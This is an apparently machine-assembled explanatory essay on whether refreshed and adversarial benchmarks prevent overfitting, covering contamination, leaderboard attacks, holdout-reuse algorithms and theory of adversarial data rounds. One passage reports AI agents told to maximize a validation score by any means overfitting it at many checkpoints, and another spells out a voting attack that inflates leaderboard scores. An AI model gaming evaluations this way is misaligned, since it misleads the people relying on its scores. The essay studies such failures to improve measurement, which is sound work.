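# Do refreshed and adversarial benchmarks prevent overfitting to the test?

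## Why test scores drift from ability, and what refreshing a test means

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, a typical example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns credit when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. The problems matter mainly as a measure of a broader ability, multi-step mathematical reasoning, which researchers cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. The score on the sample is useful because people can use it to estimate the score on the larger set.

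For that estimate to work, the model must meet the items cold. Developers therefore train a model on one part of their data and keep the other part, the holdout set, out of training. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 holdout questions correctly, and nobody used those questions in building it, then its accuracy on new questions from the same source is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%. (The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000, or about 1.3 points.)

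A test score reliably reflects ability only if nobody has already used the questions, and researchers routinely break this condition. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a single set of tiny images.

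### How a score comes apart from the ability

The most direct cause is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Developers train language models on text scraped in bulk from the web, where benchmarks are also published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the routes. A crawler may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and worked solutions that keep a problem's structure, or a fine-tuning set may contain questions much like those in the test. Some developers include test items on purpose. Filters that look for matching strings miss paraphrases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count reworded copies as contamination too. They acknowledge that this is debated, because outsiders can hardly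 tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out.

Contamination also affects test items unevenly. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones, which specialists write and fewer people copy. Any valid signal that remains then comes from a small number of difficult items.

A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that became an industry standard. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended another. It compared the problem to handing out the questions and answers before an exam. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of the problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, which keeping the problems secret would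 not fix.

Adaptive overfitting is a gain on a test that comes from choosing models by their earlier scores on that test, and that disappears on new data. It can happen without any leaked questions. Suppose 100 teams each submit a model that would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and the models' mistakes are independent. On a 1,000-question test, the luckiest model will score about 83%. If every team then builds on that model, the leaderboard will show about three points of progress that isn't real.

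Policy by the Numbers, a Google blog, describes this mechanism in machine learning competitions. When a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model comes to depend on the holdout data, and its public score can keep rising while its true performance stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from contamination because information from the benchmark leaks into developers' decisions even when the training data are clean.

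Reusing a test makes adaptive overfitting more likely but does not guarantee it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models and compare them on a validation set, the data that developers consult while building a model. Some agents could see those data directly and were told to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on untouched data. Other agents received a neutral instruction and saw only scores. A separate agent that never saw the validation data could largely match these agents' results from a 32-token summary of their strategy. That would be hard to explain if the strategy had relied on quirks of the validation set.

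A score can also mislead without any leak or tuning if the test is too narrow for the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it handles large numbers. About 27% of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means choosing items from data that is readily available.

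These cases are connected by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first made this observation about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized it into the familiar wording, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the problem to optimization, which amplifies slight differences between what people measure and what they want. For example, height correlates with basketball skill, but a team that drafts on height alone will pass over better players. Similarly, *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites researchers who found that fine-tuning models on some benchmarks lowered their performance on others.

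### Three kinds of refreshing

One response is to use a dynamic benchmark, whose maintainers replace or add items over time. The term covers three quite different operations, which an invented example can help distinguish. Suppose a test contains 1,000 product reviews, drawn at random from all those posted on one website in 2024, and a model must label each review positive or negative. Model A gets 95% right and model B gets 90%.

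The maintainers could draw another 1,000 reviews from the same 2024 pile. The benchmark would still measure accuracy on that website's 2024 reviews, so old and new scores would be comparable. If model A fell to 91%, a larger drop than chance would plausibly produce, the likely causes would be contamination or adaptive overfitting. But a fresh sample doesn't make the benchmark less narrow. If the pile contains hardly any sarcasm, the new sample will contain hardly any either. A fresh sample also doesn't help if A's developers trained on the whole pile.

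Or the maintainers could collect reviews that shoppers posted last month, after both models had finished training. A benchmark that keeps adding new material with known dates is a rolling benchmark. Chen and colleagues discuss one example, LiveCodeBench, which gathers new problems from coding competitions. Dates protect well against copying, though not perfectly, since competitions sometimes reuse old problems. The drawback is distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of items in two data sets. Last month's reviews concern other products and use newer slang. If model A now scores 91%, nobody can tell from the score alone whether A had memorized old reviews or the new ones are harder. Chen and colleagues therefore want the makers of dynamic benchmarks to check that complexity stays stable between versions, but concede that measuring complexity accurately remains difficult.

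Finally, the maintainers could use adversarial data collection. They would pay people to write reviews while watching model A's answers, and keep the ones A gets wrong, such as "The box was lovely. I should have bought just the box." The benchmark would then measure accuracy on reviews that are hard for A, so A would score zero by construction. If model B's mistakes have nothing to do with A's, B would still score about 90% and rank first, although it is the worse model on reviews in general.

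Of these operations, only drawing a fresh sample leaves the measured quantity unchanged. Accuracy on last month's reviews, or on sarcastic ones, may well be more useful to know than accuracy on the 2024 reviews, but it is a different quantity, so a drop in score after such a change is weak evidence that the old score was inflated.

The generator is whatever produces the new items: annotators, a template, a language model, or an attacker trained for the purpose. Every generator is likely to have blind spots, which are kinds of failure that its items don't expose. If none of the paid writers thinks of reviews that mix two languages, model A can keep failing on such reviews without any effect on its score. New items also age quickly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people soon copy a newly released benchmark across repositories, forums and derivative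 data sets, and that even gated benchmarks can reach training data indirectly.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers who work on language models turned to refreshing because their benchmarks kept saturating, meaning that scores no longer distinguished the best models. GLUE, a collection of English-language understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, and its makers thought the methods of the day could not solve it. It saturated within a year, whereas the older image benchmarks MNIST and ImageNet took several years (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022, *Dynatask*). Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found humans in 23rd place on GLUE's leaderboard and 8th on that of its successor, SuperGLUE. They considered the comparison unfair, partly because on one SuperGLUE task the human baseline covered only 3% of the test items.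 The same high-scoring models also failed on simple challenge examples.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform based on the hypothesis that researchers would make faster progress by evaluating models and collecting data "dynamically, with humans and models in the loop". Work on the platform proceeds in rounds, each starting with one or more of the best current models as targets. An annotator writes an example intended to fool the target and immediately sees the model's answer. When the model errs, other people check that the annotator's own answer is right. The confirmed examples are used to test existing models and to train stronger ones, which become the targets of the next round.

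Dynabench opened with four tasks: inference between sentences, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. By 2022, Thrush and colleagues counted 24 tasks, 38 rounds and 559,229 examples. Kiela and colleagues chose the adversarial setting because they cared more about a system's worst case than its average case, since the worst case matters when people rely on a system in critical settings. They estimated that each example in one adversarial data set cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary ones, but bet that the adversarial sets would last longer.

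The hypothesis is about the speed of progress, which is a separate matter from whether the resulting scores are trustworthy. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial writing can produce unnatural data, and that annotators may fixate on one weakness while newer models lose what older ones had learned. They propose testing on all past rounds plus any good static test set, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. Another objection is that no one can account for future models that were never in the loop. They call this "a very valid criticism" and hope that a varied group of current models is a reasonable approximation.

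### Two open questions, and why safety sharpens them

Kiela and colleagues' proposal depends heavily on the claim that annotators who exploit vulnerabilities will fix any model bias "in the limit", as long as testers keep the earlier rounds in play. That holds only if the annotators eventually find every vulnerability. If they miss some, developers who train on the annotators' examples will raise the score without fixing the failures those examples never cover. Refreshing may then move overfitting into the annotators' blind spots rather than remove it. Improvement may also stop early, since the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress in dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few iterations.

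Changing the test also raises the question of whether scores stay comparable. Kiela and colleagues thought this was probably the main obstacle to adoption, but noted that machine translation researchers accept that scores on the 2014 and 2016 test sets are not comparable, and the field has managed. That is a fair answer for a yearly contest in which all the current models are tested on the same version. It is less helpful for judging whether this year's model is better than last year's when the two were tested on different versions. That comparison requires linking, which means placing scores from different versions on one scale.

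Both questions matter more when the score concerns safety. If an ordinary test of ability misses a weakness, users occasionally get a wrong answer, roughly in proportion to how often the case comes up. But someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model will look for a kind of request that works and use it every time, so a blind spot that affects a tiny share of ordinary requests can affect all of the attacker's. A model might refuse 99% of the harmful requests in a test and still offer no protection against a method that the test's generator never tried. This is why developers practise red teaming, deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do, and why it matters so much who or what does the attacking.

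Comparable scores also matter for safety. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering, the ability SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure, as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. Forecasting requires scores that mean the same thing from year to year. For tests of safety itself, Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often target concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness, so two versions of a test may differ in what their makers count as a failure.

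## What theory says about using one test set many times

Testing many models on the same holdout set does surprisingly little harm, as long as nobody chose the models in the light of their scores. Suppose developers settle on k models and then test them all on n items, drawn at random from the larger set they care about. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard result: the chance that any of the k scores misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The margin of error therefore grows only as √((log k)/n). With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees a margin of 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 9.4 points for a million. (The first figure exceeds the 2.5 points given earlier for an 80% score because this cruder formula has to hold for any accuracy.)

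Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculated a tighter bound for ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation images researchers use to compare image classifiers. If every model had the typical accuracy of 75.6%, researchers could test 257,397 models and, with 95% probability, every score would be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

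The guarantee no longer holds once developers use earlier scores to decide what to submit next, which is how adaptive overfitting arises. A proof that covers this case has to count every model the developer might have submitted under any sequence of scores. An exact score on n items can take n + 1 values, so there may be as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) such models, as Mania and colleagues note. The logarithm of that number is roughly k log n, so the guaranteed margin grows from order √((log k)/n) to order √(k/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

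### A good score from pure guessing

A simple attack shows that the √(k/n) term is not just a result of a loose proof. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items and a contestant knows nothing about the subject. The contestant submits 100 lists of random answers and gets a score for each. By luck, some lists score 51% or 52% and others 48% or 49%. The contestant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half, so a 48% list becomes a 52% list. The contestant then submits the most common answer to each item across the 100 lists.

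After the reversals, each list agrees with the answer key on about 51.3% of items on average. This edge is useless in a single list, but the vote adds up the edges of all the lists while their random errors partly cancel. By a normal approximation, the expected score is Φ(0.8·√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or about 60% after 100 submissions and 79% after 1,000. On fresh items the final list would score 50%, because the contestant has learned only parts of one answer key. Keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 random lists would have given about 55%, the milder effect that the log k formula describes.

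Blum and Hardt proved that a near-identical attack, which drops the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, inflates a score by an amount of order √(k/n). They also simulated it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for the public score to imitate the competition platform Kaggle. The public score was strongly inflated, while the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the published scores is a weak defense because the proof holds whenever they are accurate to within 1/√n, or about three percentage points on a 1,000-item test. Kaggle rounded much more finely, to 0.00001.

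Real developers don't submit random guesses, but Mania and colleagues compare the attack to selective ensembling, the ordinary practice of combining the predictions of models that scored well. The attack also needs very little adaptivity, since only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

### Two repairs that keep the old set

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, relies on the fact that a leaderboard only has to report the best result so far, not every submission's score. The organizer picks a step size, say one point, and scores each new submission privately. If the submission beats the published best by more than the step, the organizer publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the published best stays the same, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

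With a one-point step, the published best can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible score histories, and so the number of models that a proof must cover. Blum and Hardt show that, with a well-chosen step, the error of the published best is at most of order ((log k)/n)^(1/3), and that no method can achieve a lower order than √((log k)/n). For 1,000 submissions (k) to a 1,000-item test (n), and ignoring constants, the two expressions come to 0.19 and 0.08, while √(k/n) comes to 1. A 19-point error would be too large for ranking models, so the theorem is more useful for showing how slowly the error grows than for estimating its size on an ordinary benchmark.

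The Ladder did better than its guarantee in Blum and Hardt's experiments. They tested a version that sets its own step size from the statistical noise against a voting attack adapted to it, and the published score rose no more than it would have by luck alone. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same top ten as Kaggle's own method. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little damage, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

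According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a company ran 50 agents on 50 accounts, the test would need about 50 times as many items for the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt avoid this problem with a more conservative version that uses one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

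*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that protects the holdout set with random noise. It needs a training set from the same source, which the analyst may study freely. The analyst can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm, for example by asking how accurate a model is. Thresholdout computes the accuracy on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold of, say, one point, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the model did not overfit. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

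The noise is large enough that swapping any single holdout item would barely change the distribution of answers, a property called differential privacy. This prevents an analyst from detecting individual items, so they can't tune a model to them. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout size n, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than n².

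The constants, however, are large. With a noise setting of 0.01 and a budget of 100, one of the paper's bounds requires 400,000 holdout items to keep each holdout figure within five points of the truth with 95% confidence. That is hundreds of times more than a typical language-model benchmark contains. Language-model developers also rarely have a training set from the same source as the benchmark, so Thresholdout is more useful to them as a proof of principle than as a tool.

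### What fresh items add

Both repairs limit how much information an old test set reveals. Maintainers can also replace the set. The effect can be estimated with simple arithmetic, though this is not a published result. Suppose they own n items and expect k submissions. If they release R sets in turn, each with n/R items and k/R submissions, the worst-case bias within a round is of order √((k/R)/(n/R)) = √(k/n), the same as for a single set of n items that receives all k submissions. The guessing contestant who reached 79% on one set of 1,000 items would also reach 79% on each of ten sets of 100, given a tenth of the submissions on each.

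The maintainers do gain one unbiased score per set, the first, because no model depends on a new set when it comes out. The contestant's list that scored 79% falls back to 50% there. Each set is smaller, though, so its scores have more sampling noise.

| Arrangement | Total items | Guessing attack's final score on each set | Unbiased first scores | Standard error of a first score near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
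| One set of 1,000 items, 1,000 submissions | 1,000 | 79% | 1 | 1.6 points |
| Ten sets of 100 items, 100 submissions each | 1,000 | 79% | 10 | 5.0 points |
| One set of 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions | 10,000 | 60% | 1 | 0.5 points |
| Ten sets of 1,000 items, 100 submissions each | 10,000 | 60% | 10 | 1.6 points |

Writing new items lowers the worst-case bias, as the bottom rows show, but only because it increases the number of items. Pooling all the items into one large test would lower the bias just as much.

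The extreme form of splitting gives every submission its own items. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) point out in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this again leaves an error of order √(k/n), now from sampling noise. With 1,000 items (n) and 100 submissions (k), each score would be based on ten items. Reusing the whole set and adding noise to the answers reduces the error to order k^(1/4)/√n. Ignoring constants, the error in this example is 0.32 with splitting and 0.10 with reuse and added noise.

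Fresh items also remove only one source of false gains from selection. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. A system that picks the best of several candidates will tend to pick a lucky one, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good teams. Over many rounds, some useless change is also likely to pass the test by chance. Using new items in every round stops the system from designing candidates around earlier results on the same items, but it prevents neither of these errors.

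### Why ordinary research may fare better than the worst case

Researchers who rebuilt old test sets have mostly found far less adaptive overfitting than √(k/n) would allow, and theorists have offered several explanations. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that an analyst who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. This assumes that researchers care only about improving on the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle.

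Mania and colleagues focus instead on how similar the models are. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and measured how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. On average, a pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% their accuracies would imply if their mistakes were independent. When two models succeed and fail on nearly the same items, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy will overstate the other's by about as much, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score. By contrast, any two of the coin-flip lists agree on only half the items.

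When this similarity is taken into account, about four times as many models can share the ImageNet test at the same level of error. If the models also all get a common set of easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest, about 100 million models can share it. Real models don't quite fit that pattern, though Mania and colleagues think the mismatch probably makes the test more reusable. These figures are for models chosen in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for adaptive choice, but it requires similarity among all the models an analyst might have submitted, which nobody can measure from existing models.

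Zrnic and Hardt make assumptions about the analyst's memory, which they model as an internal state that each new score updates. A "progressive" analyst discounts the past by a factor λ at every step, much as people give recent evidence more weight. A "conservative" analyst gives new scores less and less weight. If the discount is fixed and a suitable algorithm supplies the scores, the error for a progressive analyst grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it would without any adaptivity. Such an analyst cannot carry out the voting attack, which gives the first list as much weight as the thousandth.

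The protection this offers depends heavily on λ. The bound contains a multiplier, log(1/(1−λ))/log(1/λ), that acts roughly like the number of past rounds still influencing the analyst. It is about 22 when λ is 0.9 and about 6,900 when λ is 0.999. Zrnic and Hardt justify the assumption partly by analogy with known human biases and partly by showing that some standard algorithms satisfy it.

### When the analyst is an AI agent

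An agent that runs thousands of experiments may keep a complete log of them. Zrnic and Hardt use a nearly identical case, a state that stores every answer received, to show that λ = 1 allows a fully adaptive analyst. An agent with such a log won't necessarily overfit, but forgetting no longer protects the test.

Similarity between models holds up better, at least for conventional searches. Mania and colleagues studied an automated search for neural network designs to classify CIFAR-10 images. Twenty randomly chosen candidates had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images. Models that accurate would agree on about 94% even if their mistakes were independent, so much of the agreement comes from accuracy alone. The similarity still allowed roughly ten times as many models to be tested as the standard bound does. An agent that tries familiar recipes will probably produce similar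 models too, but one that has worked out how to combine the lucky parts of many runs will not.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) raises a difficulty for the Ladder explanation by considering leaderboards that score models on several criteria and let users choose the weights. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each is the best of the three under some weighting, so each would count as a new record for some users. More records mean more feedback, which weakens the Ladder's protection because it depends on feedback being rare.

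Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria and a fixed error, the necessary test size grows as log k, where k is the number of submissions. When the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the necessary test size grows as √k, the same rate needed to estimate every submission's score accurately. For 10,000 submissions, log k is about 9 and √k is 100, ignoring constant factors.

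Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four real language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. The attacker submitted random "routers", programs that send each question to one of two language models, and combined them by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard revealed only new records on the overall score. In the other, it revealed the task-by-task results of any router that no earlier submission dominated. The attacker's final router came first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 49% of trials under the first condition and 95% under the second, averaged over the benchmarks. The attacker needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and used 32,768 on the others. Few human teams would submit that often, but an automated search could. They leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

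Sun and colleagues offer a guarantee designed for self-improving systems. Their procedure, REUSE, tells the system only whether it accepted one of the proposed changes, and which one. Later proposals can then depend on the test only through that sequence of decisions, so the procedure divides a fixed error allowance, say 5%, among all possible sequences. With eight candidates per round, there are about 80 trillion possible sequences by round 200 after five acceptances. The improvement needed for acceptance stays manageable because it depends on that number only through its logarithm. Suppose a candidate and the current system differ on 5% of 10,000 test items. By the paper's formula, a true improvement of roughly 0.9 points is detectable in the first round, and one of roughly 2.3 points by round 200. Small improvements therefore gradually become impossible to confirm with the same test.

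In their experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover, over 200 rounds and 30 repetitions. Up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted no false ones. With the smaller test set of 2,000 items, reusing the test set inflated the final gain by less than half a point on average, which is modest compared with the true gains of about four to seven points. A simpler correction that ignores adaptivity also accepted no false changes, although it made much less progress on the smaller test set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that careless selection lets useless changes through, but weak evidence that adaptivity was the cause.

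Limiting feedback may also do little harm to an agent's results. Bertran and colleagues reduced the Ladder to a single bit indicating whether the agent's latest model beat the previous best. On all eight of their data sets, agents with this feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation items, a limit of 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. By the same formula, raising the limit to 5,000 submissions would widen the margin at the seventh improvement only to about 7.1 points.

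These guarantees all assume that information about the test reaches the developer or agent only through the scores. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might have memorized some of the validation data before the experiment began. Neither noise nor one-bit answers would keep that information out. They saw no sign of this in their results but suggest testing on data collected after the model's training cutoff. Contamination is a stronger argument for new items than reuse alone, because no rule for reusing an old set can make up for it.

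## What theory says about adversarial rounds

New items guard against contamination wherever they come from, but people who run adversarial rounds also expect each round to produce a better model. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) model such rounds mathematically and prove, as mentioned earlier, that progress can stall after a few iterations. They assume highly competent annotators and developers, so careless work cannot explain the stall.

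### How the model works

Suppose a classifier labels each item as one of two things, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". The target data are all the items people care about, in the proportions in which they occur. The starting data are an ordinary first collection, which may contain very few items of some important kind. A perfect classifier exists, but on any data set developers can only get the error rate down to some small ε, say 1%. Shirali and colleagues ask whether adversarial rounds can push the error on the target data far below ε, because the last 1% may contain the cases that matter in use.

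In each round, developers fit a classifier to the current data. Annotators then find all its errors and return them in the same proportions as in the target data. The organizers mix these errors with the starting data and every earlier batch of errors, for instance in equal shares, to make the data for the next round. At the end, all the classifiers label each item by majority vote.

If developers could reach zero error on their data, a majority vote of three classifiers would always be correct. Each new classifier would get every earlier batch of errors right, so no two of them would make the same mistake.

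### What three rounds achieve

If each classifier's error on its training data is at most a small ε, classifiers can share only a few mistakes. Suppose the starting data are the same as the target data and the organizers give each part of a mixture an equal share. Classifier 1 errs on at most ε of the target data. Classifier 2 trains on a mixture that is half target data and half classifier 1's errors. Its error on the whole mixture is at most ε, so its error on either half is at most 2ε. Classifier 3's mixture has three equal parts, so its error on any one part is at most 3ε.

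The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so the overlaps between their errors limit how often it fails:

- Classifier 2 repeats at most 2ε of classifier 1's errors, which make up at most ε of the target data. The overlap is at most 2ε².
- Classifier 3 repeats at most 3ε of classifier 1's errors, for an overlap of at most 3ε².
- Classifier 3 repeats at most 3ε of classifier 2's errors, which make up at most 2ε of the target data. The overlap is at most 6ε².

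The total is 11ε². If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of the target data, compared with 1% for classifier 1 alone. The bound is somewhat loose because it assumes each classifier can make all its allowed errors on every part of its mixture at once. Correcting for this lowers the total to about 6ε².

When the starting data differ from the target data, the bound becomes 11ε² + 8εd, where d is the largest difference between the two data sets in how often any two classifiers disagree. With ε at 1% and d at 10%, the vote errs on at most 0.91% of the target data. That is much worse than the 0.11% guaranteed when the data sets match, but classifier 1 alone is only guaranteed to err on at most ε + d, or 11%. Adversarial rounds therefore help a great deal when the first collection was unrepresentative, provided that the annotators search all of the target data.

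### Why more rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also prove that more than three rounds may not guarantee any further progress. For any number of rounds, any mixing shares and any voting weights, there are cases in which the vote's error is at least ε²/8. If ε is 1%, this minimum is 0.00125%, or one item in 80,000.

The proof constructs such a case. Suppose ε is 1% and the target data consist of 80,000 equally common items. Each classifier gets 200 of them wrong. One of the 200 is the same item every time, and the other 199 are items that no earlier classifier missed. The annotators report the shared item in every round, but it is only one of 200 errors in each batch. A later classifier that misses it again has an error rate of 0.5% on each earlier batch, which is within the 1% allowance. Since every classifier gets this item wrong, no vote can correct it.

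The construction has a limited supply of new mistakes, so after 200 rounds it starts to reuse old classifiers. With 200 batches in the mixture, at least one has a share of 0.5% or less, whatever shares the organizers choose. A classifier can get that entire batch wrong, err on 0.5% of the rest, and still stay within its 1% error allowance, so it can repeat all of an old classifier's mistakes. With equal shares, classifier number t may err on up to tε of any single part of its data, so when ε is 1%, the hundredth classifier may get an entire part wrong. Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a model losing earlier abilities as it trains on new material.

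This weakens Kiela and colleagues' claim about fixing every bias in the long run, because the shared mistake survives in this model even though the organizers keep every batch. A stricter rule could require an error below ε on each batch separately. That would prevent a classifier from repeating all the mistakes in an old batch, but the shared mistake would still survive at least the first 200 rounds, because it never makes up more than 0.5% of a batch.

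The example above needs classifiers that can label 80,000 items in any pattern. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar floor for very simple classifiers, which only pick out two intervals on a line, so the stall does not depend on highly flexible models.

### When some labels are random

People often disagree about the right label. Shirali and colleagues model this by assuming that a share δ of the target data has coin-flip labels, on which any classifier is wrong half the time. If δ is 5% and ε is 1%, classifier 1 errs on 2.5% of the target data because of coin flips and on at most 1% for other reasons, so at least 71% of the errors that the annotators return are coin-flip items. After these errors are mixed equally with the starting data, coin-flip items make up at least 38% of the data for the next round, up from 5%. By the paper's recursion, their share is still at least a third after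 five rounds of collection.

The theorem shows that when δ is larger than ε, the share of random items stays above a constant for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Classifiers trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on items with clear labels. The problem is likely to be worst for contested concepts such as harmlessness, where people will disagree about many of a model's apparent failures.

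Checking labels helps. In the 20-round experiment in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), additional workers verified each example and the organizers discarded those with low agreement. They discarded adversarial examples only slightly more often than others, so disagreement was not a major problem in that collection.

### Nesting the rounds

Shirali and colleagues also looked for a design that beats the ε² limit, and proposed treating a whole three-round process as a single step. The first three rounds produce a vote. Annotators find the errors of that vote, the organizers mix them into the starting data, and another three rounds produce a second vote. The third vote is produced the same way, with the errors of both earlier votes mixed in, and a final vote combines all three. The process has to run in sequence, because separate teams working in parallel might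 find the same weaknesses.

The final error is at most 543ε³ + 300ε²d, and it can provably be as large as ε³/2 in the worst case. This is worse than the hoped-for order ε⁴, the square of what three rounds achieve, because each classifier in the second stage can still repeat the first vote's errors at a rate of order ε. Multiplying that rate by the first vote's error of order ε² gives an error of order ε³.

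The table shows what the bounds amount to when the starting and target data are the same, in errors per million items.

| Error of one classifier (ε) | Errors, one classifier | Three rounds: upper bound | Any number of plain rounds: worst-case floor | Nested design, nine rounds: upper bound | Nested design: worst-case floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 27,500 | 313 | 67,875 | 63 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,100 | 12.5 | 543 | 0.5 |
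| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 0.125 | 0.543 | 0.0005 |

At ε = 1%, going from three rounds to nine only halves the guaranteed error. Above about 2%, the guarantee for nine rounds is worse than for three, and at 5% it is worse than for a single classifier. These are upper bounds with crude constants, so the nested design may do better in practice. But a third level of nesting would take 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no experiment with more than 20.

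### What the simulations add

A worst case may never come up in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on two data sets, CIFAR-10 and a 50,000-pair sample of SNLI. In SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They first trained a base model and kept only the items it labeled correctly, which guaranteed that a perfect classifier existed. They then repeatedly trained new classifiers, giving more weight to items that earlier ones had missed, and measured the error of the classifiers' vote after each round. They ran this 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random initializations.

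On both data sets, the average error leveled off above zero, even though a zero-error classifier existed. This matters more than the leveling off itself, which any bounded score must eventually do. In the image task, the spread between runs also stayed about the same from round to round, which the paper interprets as good runs staying good and bad runs staying bad.

That last inference is doubtful, because the spread would also stay constant if runs kept changing places. The paper's correlations suggest that some did. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the vote's error at round 4 and its error at round 25 was 0.18. On SNLI, the correlation between rounds 6 and 20 was −0.27. Neither correlation was significant.

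Another early measure predicted the outcome better. It is the share of the overlap between pairs of classifiers' errors that falls on items the vote also got wrong. In the worst-case construction this share is 100%, because the only mistake any two classifiers have in common is the one they all make. The measure correlated with the final error at r = 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and r = 0.68 on SNLI. The proof's mechanism therefore seems to operate in ordinary training, though it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs on CIFAR-10 and just under half on SNLI.

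Shirali and colleagues conclude that progress from adversarial rounds reaches a limit "no matter how long we run them for". Their evidence comes from runs of roughly 20 to 25 rounds on very small networks, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters. It supports the claim that progress can stall without a contrived data set, but it doesn't show at what level a large language model would stall, or whether hundreds of rounds would make a difference.

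### What the theorems assume

The lower bound on error is a worst-case result. Shirali and colleagues note that it does not rule out a lucky sequence of classifiers whose error becomes arbitrarily small. The upper bounds hold for every sequence, but only if the annotators find every kind of error.

Real annotators fall short of this. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), an early three-round collection of sentence pairs, roughly one in five examples in the first round was a verified model error, and the rate across all rounds was below one in ten. Annotators needed more attempts and more time per error in later rounds. They produced the examples they could think of, which are not a proportional sample of everything the model gets wrong.

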